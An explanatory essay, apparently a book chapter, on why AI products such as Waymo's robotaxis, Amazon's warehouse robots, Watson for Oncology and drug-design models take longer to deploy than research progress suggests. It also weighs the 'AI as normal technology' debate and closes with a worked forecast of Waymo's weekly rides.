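
Software is easiest to use when the information it needs already exists in the right form. Mammogram software reads a digital image that the hospital already stores. Watson for Oncology needed a patient's history, which a nurse at one Florida hospital typed in by hand, but even this cost little compared with IBM's fee. MD Anderson tried to automate that step as part of a project that cost $62.1 million.

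Karpathy thinks this also explains why AI has been so useful to programmers. Code is text, and programmers already have tools that show exactly what an AI has changed, so they can check it quickly. Slides have no such tools, so somebody has to build them first. Patel wasn't convinced, because he had tried to get language models to rewrite transcripts, and a friend had tried many ways of getting them to write good flashcards. Both tasks involve only text, yet the results disappointed them. Karpathy conceded that code is also more structured than most writing. Ready-made tools probably help, but they can't make up for poor output from the model.

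The machine's price can also outweigh everything else, as it may have done with Amazon's Blue Jay. Karpathy said Waymo had few cars because they weren't economical once it paid for operation, maintenance and the initial investment. Waymo's fleet has grown considerably since he spoke, but the company still loses money. Nearly half of its miles in California are driven without a passenger, so the fare for each mile with a passenger has to cover the wear from almost two miles of driving.

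Maintenance includes keeping the system's knowledge up to date. Waymo must revise its maps when streets change, and Watson's trainers had to update it by hand as new treatment guidelines came out. Improving a system also creates work. The newer version of one mammogram model gave its top risk score to more of the cancers than the older version did, so a hospital that switched to it would have reason to recheck its thresholds.

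The people around the system also have to change how they work. This can cause new problems, such as the extra minor injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses and the loss of skill that doctors may suffer when they rely on software.

Some of the work falls on people who never bought the system, such as the emergency dispatchers who had to keep phoning Waymo during the power cut. Karpathy also lists law, insurance and public reaction as difficulties, and gives the example of people who put traffic cones on Waymo's cars. He expects other kinds of AI to meet similar resistance.

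### The cases side by side

Most of these cases fit Karpathy's view that products take longer to develop when their failures do serious damage. Amazon's mobile robots, whose failures usually cause only a short delay, became dependable long before driverless taxis. Blue Jay is an exception, since its mistakes presumably did little damage and Amazon still dropped it within months. The speed of feedback also matters, because engineers can correct only the errors they know about. A stow robot's makers learn of a dropped item in seconds, while a drug's makers may wait years to learn whether patients live longer.

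| Case | Cost of an error | How soon it shows | Control over the environment | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's mobile robots | Usually a short delay | Seconds | Very high: marked and fenced floor | Workers handle the goods and retrieve fallen items |
| Amazon's stow robot | A dropped or damaged item | Seconds | High for the shelves, low for the products | One person feeds three robots; others collect drops |
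| Waymo's taxis | Usually a blocked street; at worst a death | Seconds for a crash, years for the death rate | Low, but Waymo chooses and maps the streets | Remote advice about every 200 miles in California |
| Tesla's driverless taxis | The same | The same | Low, but Tesla chooses the cities and hours | Remote staff sometimes drive; Tesla doesn't say how often |
| Mammogram software in Sweden | A missed cancer or needless tests | Up to two years or more for a missed cancer | Moderate: standard images, varied patients | At least one radiologist reads every scan |
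| Watson for Oncology | A worse treatment | Months or years, if anyone checks | Low: patients, records and guidelines vary | A doctor makes every decision |
| AI-designed cancer drugs | A failed trial or harm to patients | Years | Low: companies select patients but can't control tumours | Chemists and doctors test every drug |

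## Why no single method has taken over

Engineers used very different methods to build the systems in these cases. Tesla uses a single neural network to drive, for example, while doctors trained Watson for Oncology to rank treatments. Yet there is a serious argument that one kind of method should eventually beat all the others.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped develop reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), argues that the same pattern recurs throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a more general program that uses far more computing power overtakes theirs.

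His first example is chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to reproduce human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers used to write software that looked for edges and simple shapes, but neural networks now learn what to look for.

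A simple calculation shows why researchers might keep repeating the mistake. Suppose that hand-built knowledge is worth as much to a program as ten times more computing power, and that the cost of computing halves every two years. A general program on the same budget catches up after

2 × log₂(10) ≈ 6.6 years,

by which time most research projects have ended. Within any one project, building in knowledge looks like the right choice.

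The history is less one-sided than Sutton suggests. The 1997 chess program also evaluated positions using thousands of features that its engineers largely chose by hand, with advice from grandmasters. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions, such as that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in a picture.

Sutton accepts that building human knowledge into a system always helps in the short term. That matters more to a company than to a research field, because the company has to sell something before cheaper computing arrives. Waymo could be right to use detailed maps in 2026 even if general methods that rely on more computing work better by 2040, as Sutton's argument suggests.

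### From a method to a product

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept the bitter lesson as an observation about methods. But in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say the lesson "has never been even close to true" for products based on AI. Social media companies, for instance, use increasingly general models to choose what people see, but the surrounding software can still contain about a million lines of code.

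Progress in AI methods has been described as a ladder of generality. Each higher rung reduces the work needed to get a computer to do a new task, so the same amount of work covers more tasks. Suppose a shop wants to sort customers' complaints by subject. On a low rung, a programmer writes rules, such as sending every message containing "refund" to the billing team. On a higher rung, machine learning needs only a few thousand complaints that someone has already sorted. With a large language model, one sentence of instructions may be enough. The shop still has to connect the model to its email, protect private data and decide what to do with a complaint that belongs in two categories.

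This reply has weakened since the essay appeared in 2025, because language models can now write much of the surrounding code, but they can't do all the work of building a product. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so a model can't learn it from text and may have to learn it separately in each organisation.

A useful comparison is between driving and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess from little more than the rules. AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. At an hour a game, two people playing nonstop would need about 5,000 years to play that many. Losing did no harm, so AlphaZero could try terrible moves and learn from the results.

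Driverless cars improve through a similar loop. Better software lets the cars drive in harder conditions, and engineers use the better data from those drives to improve the software again. But a company has to show that each version is reasonably safe before it drives much more. Suppose a company increases its driverless mileage tenfold in each round. It would need six rounds to go from 1,000 miles to a billion. If improving the cars, testing them and getting permission takes three years per round, the whole process takes 18 years. Faster computers would shorten only part of each round. Narayanan and Kapoor say the real process took more than two decades.

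Simulation lets engineers avoid some of this delay. But a computer can't simulate a street as exactly as it can simulate chess, because nobody can write down everything that might happen on a street.

### When a general method spreads quickly

A general method is most likely to spread quickly where data are plentiful, trial and error is cheap and safe, and feedback is quick and clear. Chess meets all these conditions, and the other tasks meet them to different degrees:

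| Task | Data | Trial and error | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Unlimited, from self-play | Almost free | A clear result in seconds |
| Writing and translation | Vast amounts of text | Cheap | Quick, but often a matter of opinion |
| Computer code | Vast amounts of code | Cheap on a test machine | Seconds, if somebody has written a good test |
| Driving | Plentiful for ordinary driving, scarce for rare events | Safe in simulation, dangerous on roads | Quick for a crash, slow for the death rate |
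| Picking single items | Growing, but little on touch and force | Fairly cheap: dropped and damaged goods | Seconds |
| Designing a protein that binds to a target | Billions of sequences, far fewer measured structures | Safe, with some laboratory cost | Usually days or weeks |
| Finding a drug that helps patients | Scarce | Slow, expensive and sometimes harmful | Years |

Language models have spread fastest in writing and code, which fits the table. Even there, some tasks give clearer feedback than others. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast sorting legal requests by area of law, which has clear right answers, with preparing a legal filing, where reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. A program can also pass its tests without doing what the customer wanted.

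Picking comes closer to meeting the conditions than driving does. It mainly lacks data on touch and force, but working robots keep collecting more, so learned models should take over more of picking well before they take over drug trials. The robots would still have to be cheap enough to install, which was a problem for Blue Jay regardless of its software.

Joshua Meier and Matthew McPartlon, two founders of the drug-design company Chai Discovery, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Chai Discovery's Bitter Lesson* that designing antibodies is a problem of scale like any other. They found their first model hard to improve because they had to understand how each of its 23 submodules behaved, and have since looked for simpler designs that get better with more data and computing. When they started the company, about one in 1,000 computer-designed antibodies bound to its target. With their second model,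 about 150 in 1,000 did.

That increase also makes learning faster. Engineers can compare 150 successful designs to see what they have in common, but they can learn very little about this from one success in 1,000. The figures are the company's own, from an interview with a venture-capital firm. Antibodies that bind still have to go through years of trials. Meier expects that better models may even lead to more laboratory testing, because each test will be more likely to succeed.

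### One model of biology or many

David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, thinks drug discovery needs many specialised models. He argued this on the journalist Derek Thompson's podcast in February 2026, in the episode *The Future of GLP-1 Drugs and AI Medicine* (Thompson, 2026). In the edited transcript, *Why AI Is 'Not Particularly Good' at Curing Disease* (Thompson, 2026), Thompson asks what Ricks would say if the big AI companies asked him how to cure cancer.

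In *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026), Ricks said that general language models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because they were trained on human language, and biology doesn't follow the same rules. Computers can predict protein structures well, but he estimated that this is perhaps a thousandth of the kinds of problem in drug discovery. He therefore expects people to build "more and more models of those narrow prediction problems".

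The conclusion doesn't follow from the weakness of language models, because a model could learn from biological data instead of text and still be broad. The thousandth is also a figure of speech, and problems that look separate may overlap, as folding and binding do. Ricks also has a commercial reason to emphasise specialised data. His firm, Lilly, lets other companies use models trained on its data if they contribute more data, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly debuts Nvidia supercomputer with fanfare*. But Lilly has also spent heavily on AI, so he is hardly hostile to it.

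The best evidence against him comes from protein research. In May 2026 the research institute Biohub released a model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences from all of life (Biohub, 2026). Researchers used software built on the model to design proteins to bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. In the laboratory, 36% to 88% of the small proteins bound to their targets, as did 15% to 29% of the antibody-like ones.

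Latent Space's *ESM* presents Biohub's model as an example of the bitter lesson in biology. AlphaFold 2 is built to compare a protein with related ones, which works poorly for antibodies because they change too fast to have useful relatives. Biohub's model instead learned general patterns from sequences. But its training data included AlphaFold 2's predictions, according to a footnote in the article, so the general method learned partly from the specialised one.

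Other scientists were impressed but had reservations. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University told Scientific American (*New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*) that his biggest question was how the software would do on proteins very different from known ones, since an earlier version had struggled with those. A model of all proteins is broader than AlphaFold 2, but it is still narrower than what Ricks was discussing because it doesn't predict how a cell or a patient will react.

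Broad models have been much less successful with cells. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with simpler methods. The task was to predict how the activity of a cell's genes changes after researchers alter one or two of them. None of the seven models beat the simple methods, one of which predicts the effect of altering two genes by adding the effects of altering each alone.

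That result may be going out of date. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites several newer comparisons in which foundation models do better on some measures, and concludes that the question is still open. Google's *CellGemma* describes a model trained on more than 564 million cell states, covering drugs, immune proteins and genetic changes. Google says the model captures nearly 50% more biological signal than a simple average.

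CellGemma fits both sides of the argument. It is a broad model that Google adapted from a general language model, but it is a sixth the size of the company's previous one. Google credits the result to design choices, such as treating each human gene as a single unit and giving the model the molecular structure of each drug. Those choices rely on the kind of human knowledge that Sutton expects to become unnecessary.

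Poor measurements may explain why general methods have done better with proteins than with cells. Cellular Intelligence, a company that builds cell models, bases this explanation on its analysis of more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels. Many laboratory methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules that show which genes are active in a cell, and adding more cells may not make up for the missing information. Protein sequences contain few enough errors for models to work well. Xaira Therapeutics is more optimistic about scale, and says its cell model, trained on 25.6 million altered cells, improves with size in the same predictable way as language models. Both claims come from companies promoting their own approach.

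The most ambitious attempt is from GenBio AI, which says it can simulate a human cell from its DNA up to its overall behaviour. In an early test, the system reproduced how imatinib acts on leukaemia cells. Scientists already understood that mechanism well, so a drug that nobody understands yet would be a harder test. The system covers two types of cell so far, and the company's co-founder David Baker, a Nobel laureate, says cell biology isn't solved.

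Ricks made a stronger argument in November 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that cancer and several other diseases would be relics of the past in less than a decade. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces his reply, in which he wrote that the map of biology is "still largely a blank page" and that randomised trials in people are the slowest step. Neither broad nor narrow models can learn from experiments that nobody has run, so his argument applies to both.

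### A lasting mixture or a transition

The current mix of methods could be permanent, because rare but serious failures may always justify separate checks, and every product may need parts that suit its surroundings. It could also be a stage in which learned models replace hand-built parts one by one. Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a neural network, and Amazon's stow robot became faster when a learned model replaced fixed rules for choosing its next move.

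These replacements are good evidence of a transition inside the software, but weaker evidence that whole systems are becoming simpler, since Tesla still needs remote staff and Amazon still needs someone to feed the robots. Engineers also add new hand-built parts while removing old ones, as Google did with CellGemma.

A part can also remain useful long after the learned model around it has improved. Suppose a driving network would cause 1,000 crashes in 100 million miles, and a separate check prevents nine in ten of them, or 900 crashes. If the network becomes a hundred times safer and the check still catches nine in ten, it prevents only nine. A company would probably keep the check if it were cheap software, but might not if it required paying for extra sensors on every car.

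The most direct test of whether learned models will eventually replace hand-built parts is to remove one part, change nothing else and count the extra failures. The test has to be repeated with each new generation of the model. If the models are replacing hand-built parts, the extra failures should keep falling until the part isn't worth keeping, and engineers shouldn't need to add new parts to replace it. If the models will always need the part, removing it should keep causing failures that a company can't accept. Companies can run much of this test in simulation, but they seldom publish the results.

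Comparing Tesla with Waymo provides a rougher public test of whether a driverless car needs lidar and detailed maps. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would have about ten in 15 million miles. A fleet with twice that rate would have about 20, which is enough of a difference to detect fairly reliably. If Tesla's driverless cars matched Waymo's rate on similar streets, with crashes counted the same way and little driving by remote staff, that would be strong evidence that cars don't need lidar or detailed maps. A much higher rate would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be the missing lidar, the missing maps or a worse network.

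In warehouses, the useful measure is the number of hours engineers spend preparing the same robot model for each new building and range of products. Biologists could test broad models on cell types absent from the training data, keeping the laboratory results hidden until the predictions are in. In November 2026 the Arc Institute, a research organisation, announced the results of its second contest for models of cells. The top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers, according to the headline of DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). A broad model that won such a contest without help from experiments on similar cells would be good evidence against Ricks.

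## What the record implies for forecasts of AI's impact

Driverless cars came years later than their makers promised, and sceptics about AI often take this as a sign that other kinds of automation will be late too. Whether that follows depends on how wrong well-informed people were about the cars and how much other work resembles driving.

### A bet on ten cities

In early 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride-sharing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He later made about a dozen similar bets, because nearly everyone he talked to disagreed with him. That April he put the probability at 60%. By 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50%, and he lost in July 2023.

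Christiano now thinks he should have said 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. Most people he asked thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on driverless cars thought it was crazy. This suggests executives such as Musk didn't represent expert opinion. But the sample was informal, and Christiano was looking for people to bet against, so he may have heard more from doubters than from people who agreed.

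Waymo reached ten markets by March 2026, about 32 months after the deadline. Christiano's date allowed just over seven years from the time of the bet, but it took nearly ten, or about a third longer.

It is less clear whether Waymo had met the terms by then. According to TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026), only invited users could ride at first in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, and Waymo planned to open the service to everyone later that year. Some of the bets also required the service to cover more than half of the commutes within each city, allowing for bad weather. That condition is much harder to check, and Waymo's withdrawal from freeways probably made it harder to meet.

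When he lost, Christiano forecast that it would probably take another 2.5 years before the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities, or 3.5 years with the commuting requirement. The first estimate pointed to about January 2026, which was only about two months early if invitation-only service counts. (Orlando isn't among the 50 largest cities, but San José is, and Waymo's Bay Area service had reached it.) That is impressively close, but Christiano had raised both numbers within a minute of posting them and told readers to take that as a sign of how unstable they were.

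Christiano accepts that, as self-driving cars showed, the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is larger than test scores suggest. But he warns against assuming that the need for reliability will hold back other uses of AI as much. Even for people, driving depends unusually heavily on staying alert and avoiding mistakes in rare moments. A software engineer, by contrast, can test a program and reconsider it before anyone uses it.

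He also noted that people who worked on driverless cars were more sceptical than he was, while the AI researchers he most respected thought his AI forecast was too low. In that forecast, made in 2023, he gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would matter as much to the economy as cheap simulations of human experts would. If the lesson of driverless cars is to listen to the people doing the work, it is a poor reason to dismiss short AI timelines. But those researchers may be too optimistic about their own field, as the heads of the car companies were.

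### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. The table gives some of the predictions, with outcomes mainly from his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) and his mid-year update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

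| Prediction made in 2018 | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in its zone | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo had something close in San Francisco by January 2025 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
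| A major city closes a large area to human drivers | Between 2027 and 2031 | No city is known to be planning it |
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| A robot that helps elderly people physically in several ways | No earlier than 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic. Many of them say "no earlier than" a given date, which helps his score because such a prediction fails only if the event comes early. A forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2100" for every event would have an excellent record, but the forecasts would be useless. Brooks's prediction about electric cars is technically correct, but it made the market look much more promising than it was. His predictions that give a latest date as well as an earliest one are a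 better test, because they also fail if the event comes late.

Brooks was too pessimistic, by about seven years, about taxis that go anywhere in their zone. He doesn't fully accept this, because remote staff help Waymo's cars and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Waymo told Hiltzik (2026) that the software always controls the car. Brooks wrote in January that robotaxis were believed to need help every few miles, far more often than California's later data show for Waymo. By the middle of the year, he had agreed to count services like Waymo's towards the 50 cities in his forecast.

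Brooks was also too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was not on a path to a real taxi service, and that the Cybercab, its car with no steering wheel, was years from any realistic use. Tesla began carrying passengers without a safety monitor three weeks later, and it opened the Cybercab to riders in September.

His prediction about 50 cities still looks safe. He argued that Waymo would end 2026 with ten cities and couldn't grow fivefold in a year. It ended with 15 areas, so it would have to more than triple that number to reach 50, which is still very unlikely.

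Brooks says people often confuse the speed of research with the speed at which companies deploy technology on a large scale, or at which a whole economy changes. The main dispute about AI's economic impact centres on this distinction.

### The case for decades

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the process that leads from AI research to its wider impact into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations gradually change to take advantage of them. Each stage has its own delays, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't produce a sudden change in how organisations work.

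Electricity is the main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor still had the same building, with machines arranged around the same drive shafts. Large gains came only after owners redesigned their factories around production lines. They also had to hire and train people differently and give workers more freedom to make decisions. They learned how to do this largely by experiment.

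Narayanan and Kapoor find a similar lag where mistakes can do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Counting users may also overstate how much popular tools change. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

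The newsletter AI as Normal Technology says that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt its thesis, which predicts slow effects even if AI improves quickly. This position is consistent, but it means that AI models' test scores can't refute the thesis, so the evidence has to come from what companies and workers do.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses people at nearly everything. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose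 from 19% to 79% in a year.

These figures show that people can adopt a general tool without waiting for their employers. They don't measure how much the tool changes the work, because a doctor who asks it for a second opinion once a month counts the same as one who asks about every patient. Employers can't redesign jobs around a tool that their staff use unofficially.

The group's second argument is that future AI may need much less data than today's. Some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so no law of nature makes learning to drive take decades. Needing less data would speed up development, although teenagers also start with years of experience of moving around and watching other people. But a car that learned to drive in 20 hours would still need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that it rarely kills anyone.

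*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to their historical comparisons. It argues that AI is less like personal computers than like search engines, social media or smartphones, which took off within years. It also argues that the slowness of institutions is a fact about institutions, not about AI. This second point is a fair objection to calling AI "normal", but it hardly matters for an economic forecast, which has to include the institutions. The reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035.

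*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree less about the next few years than their titles suggest. In a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both sides agree that AI will spread gradually until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning a system that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They also agree that such a system would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. Three of the *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

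### Bottlenecks and weak links

Growth economics offers another reason to expect modest effects, at least at first. In a 2017 paper on AI and growth, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones considered an economy in which production needs many tasks that can't easily replace one another. Output then depends mostly on the tasks that remain slow, which Charles Jones calls weak links.

A much simpler version of the argument needs only one formula. Suppose that launching a product takes a fixed amount of work, and AI does a share s of it k times faster. The output from each hour of work rises by a factor of

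1 / (1 − s + s/k)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | If AI is 10 times faster | If AI is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times the output | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times |

If AI can do only half the work and already does that half quickly, making it ten times faster saves very little time, because nearly all the remaining time goes on the other half. Designing a drug molecule faster, for example, doesn't shorten the clinical trials.

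Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, make a similar argument about knowledge work. They divide it into deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result, and say AI mainly shortens the second stage. If an engineer spent 30% of the week writing code, a machine that wrote it instantly would raise the engineer's output by at most 43%.

But AI may automate the weak links too, and the lower rows of the table show the effect. With the faster AI, going from 90% to 99% automation raises output much more than automating the first 90% did. Slow early growth is therefore poor evidence that growth will stay slow, but growth doesn't have to speed up either. If AI worked instantly and took over 2% of the remaining human work each year, output per hour would grow by about 2% a year, an ordinary rate for a rich country.

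Both camps accept this reasoning. They say in a joint statement that when AI automates one part of AI research, something else will hold the process back, so research will speed up but not dramatically. Strong AGI would be different, because it could move on to each new bottleneck as well as a person could. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits lie outside the machine, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They are right about some limits, such as the year doctors must wait to see how patients do after a year of treatment. Their argument is weaker for limits that consist of paperwork or unwritten knowledge, which a capable enough system might learn to deal with. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself.

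### Do AI agents face the same problem as cars?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding and fixing a software fault. Agents also show a gap between a demonstration and a dependable product. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software tasks by how long they take skilled people, then estimates the length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR's first estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes. For an 80% success rate, it was 27 minutes.

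If the curve that connects those two results continued, 95% success would require tasks of about two minutes. This figure is an extrapolation, since METR's tests can't measure such high success rates well. Newer models can handle much longer tasks, but the longest task a model can sometimes complete will always be longer than the longest task a company can rely on it to complete.

A low success rate matters much less when somebody, or something, can check the work and try again. Suppose an agent gets a programming task right 80% of the time, and automatic tests catch 95% of its bad answers. On each attempt, it gives a good answer with a probability of 80%, a bad answer that the tests miss with a probability of 1%, and a bad answer that they catch with a probability of 19%. If it can try three times and its attempts are unrelated, the chance of ending up with a good answer is

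0.8 × (1 + 0.19 + 0.19²) ≈ 98%

The chance of an undetected bad answer is about 1.2%. If the tests caught only half of the bad answers, that would rise to 11%, and further attempts would hardly reduce it, so better tests would matter more than more attempts. A driverless car usually can't test and retry in this way, because it can't undo a collision.

This helps to explain why AI coding spread so quickly. In February, Andrej Karpathy said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Months earlier, he had described the slow march of nines. His February comment is one expert's impression, but automated driving never changed that much in two months.

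Programmers still put a lot of work into the checks on code that AI writes. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, said the safeguards there include large numbers of tests, automated security reviews and programs that feed in random data every day to find faults (quoted in Willison, September 2026). He said that without them the code can become a mess that is hard to maintain.

AI use across the whole economy has grown more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms that had recently used AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. Later readings are about twice as high, partly because the bureau broadened its question. The survey counts a firm the same way whether it uses AI for one task or for everything, so it is weak evidence about productivity. The results so far are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's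 view, but also with the early part of a much faster rise.

Work resembles driving when a mistake does harm before anyone can catch it. Examples include operating machinery near people, directing ambulances, and advising patients with no doctor involved. Automated share trading is another example. It may have contributed to a sudden market crash in 2010, which led to new rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Translating a contract, searching old research and writing most kinds of software are different because someone can check the result before relying on it.

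Many tasks fall between the two, and where they fall depends partly on how a company designs the product. Both camps in the joint statement say they wouldn't be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. But if the software shows the customer the flight before paying, most mistakes waste only a few seconds. The customer has to check the booking, though, so the software saves less effort.

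### How to make a forecast

One practical forecast is when Waymo will give a million paid rides in a week. Once the service worked, it grew very fast. By February 2026 it had given just over 20 million rides, 15 million of them in 2025, according to Waymo (2026). Weekly rides rose tenfold in the 22 months to March 2026, when they reached 500,000, according to Oh, in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. At that pace, they would have reached a million in about October 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that the company aimed to reach a million weekly rides by the end of the year. In December its latest published figure was still "more than 500,000".

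A better forecast takes five steps.

1. **Name the milestone.** It should be specific enough that two people who disagree now would later agree on whether it had happened. Here it is a million paid rides in one week, in the United States, with nobody in the driver's seat. The evidence should also match the milestone. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides, pairs benchmarks with new methods, trials of how much a tool helps people with products, surveys with early use, and economic statistics with wider change.
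2. **State the reliability it needs.** Waymo's cars are already safe enough for regulators to allow them on city streets, but not on California's freeways. If their failure rate stays the same, twice as many rides will also mean twice as many blocked streets and closed lanes entered by mistake.
3. **Estimate how long feedback takes.** Waymo took at least two months to find out that its summer freeway fix had failed, and another failed fix could cost half a year.
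4. **List the delays that engineers don't control.** Waymo needs California's permission to return to the freeways, and it needs more cars. At 16 rides a day for each car, a million rides a week would take about 8,900 cars, roughly twice the present fleet. The same sum would have cast doubt on the 2026 target in spring, when Waymo had about 3,800.
5. **Give a range and a probability.** A single date hides how uncertain the forecast is. The range should include a case in which things go badly.

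In the fast case, Waymo solves its freeway problem by April 2027 and then grows as fast as it did from 2024 to early 2026. If it now gives 550,000 rides a week, it will reach a million a week in about September 2027.

For the middle case, it makes sense to use the growth rate from a period that includes setbacks. Waymo gave 250,000 rides a week in April 2025, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, so growth since then has averaged about 60% a year. At that rate, it would reach a million rides a week in about March 2028. Even this may be optimistic. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very high for a complex technology. At that rate, Waymo would reach a million in about October 2028.

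In the slow case, Waymo's rides grow only as fast as its fleet. Its recalls suggest that the fleet grew by about 120 cars a month between June and November. At that pace, Waymo would reach a million rides a week at the end of 2029.

A reasonable forecast is therefore an 80% chance that Waymo gets there between September 2027 and December 2029, with March 2028 as the best single guess. The 80% is a judgment, because the chance of another failed fix can't be calculated. The forecast should move towards 2027 if Waymo is back on the freeways by spring and adding several hundred cars a month, and towards 2029 if its next fix fails as well.
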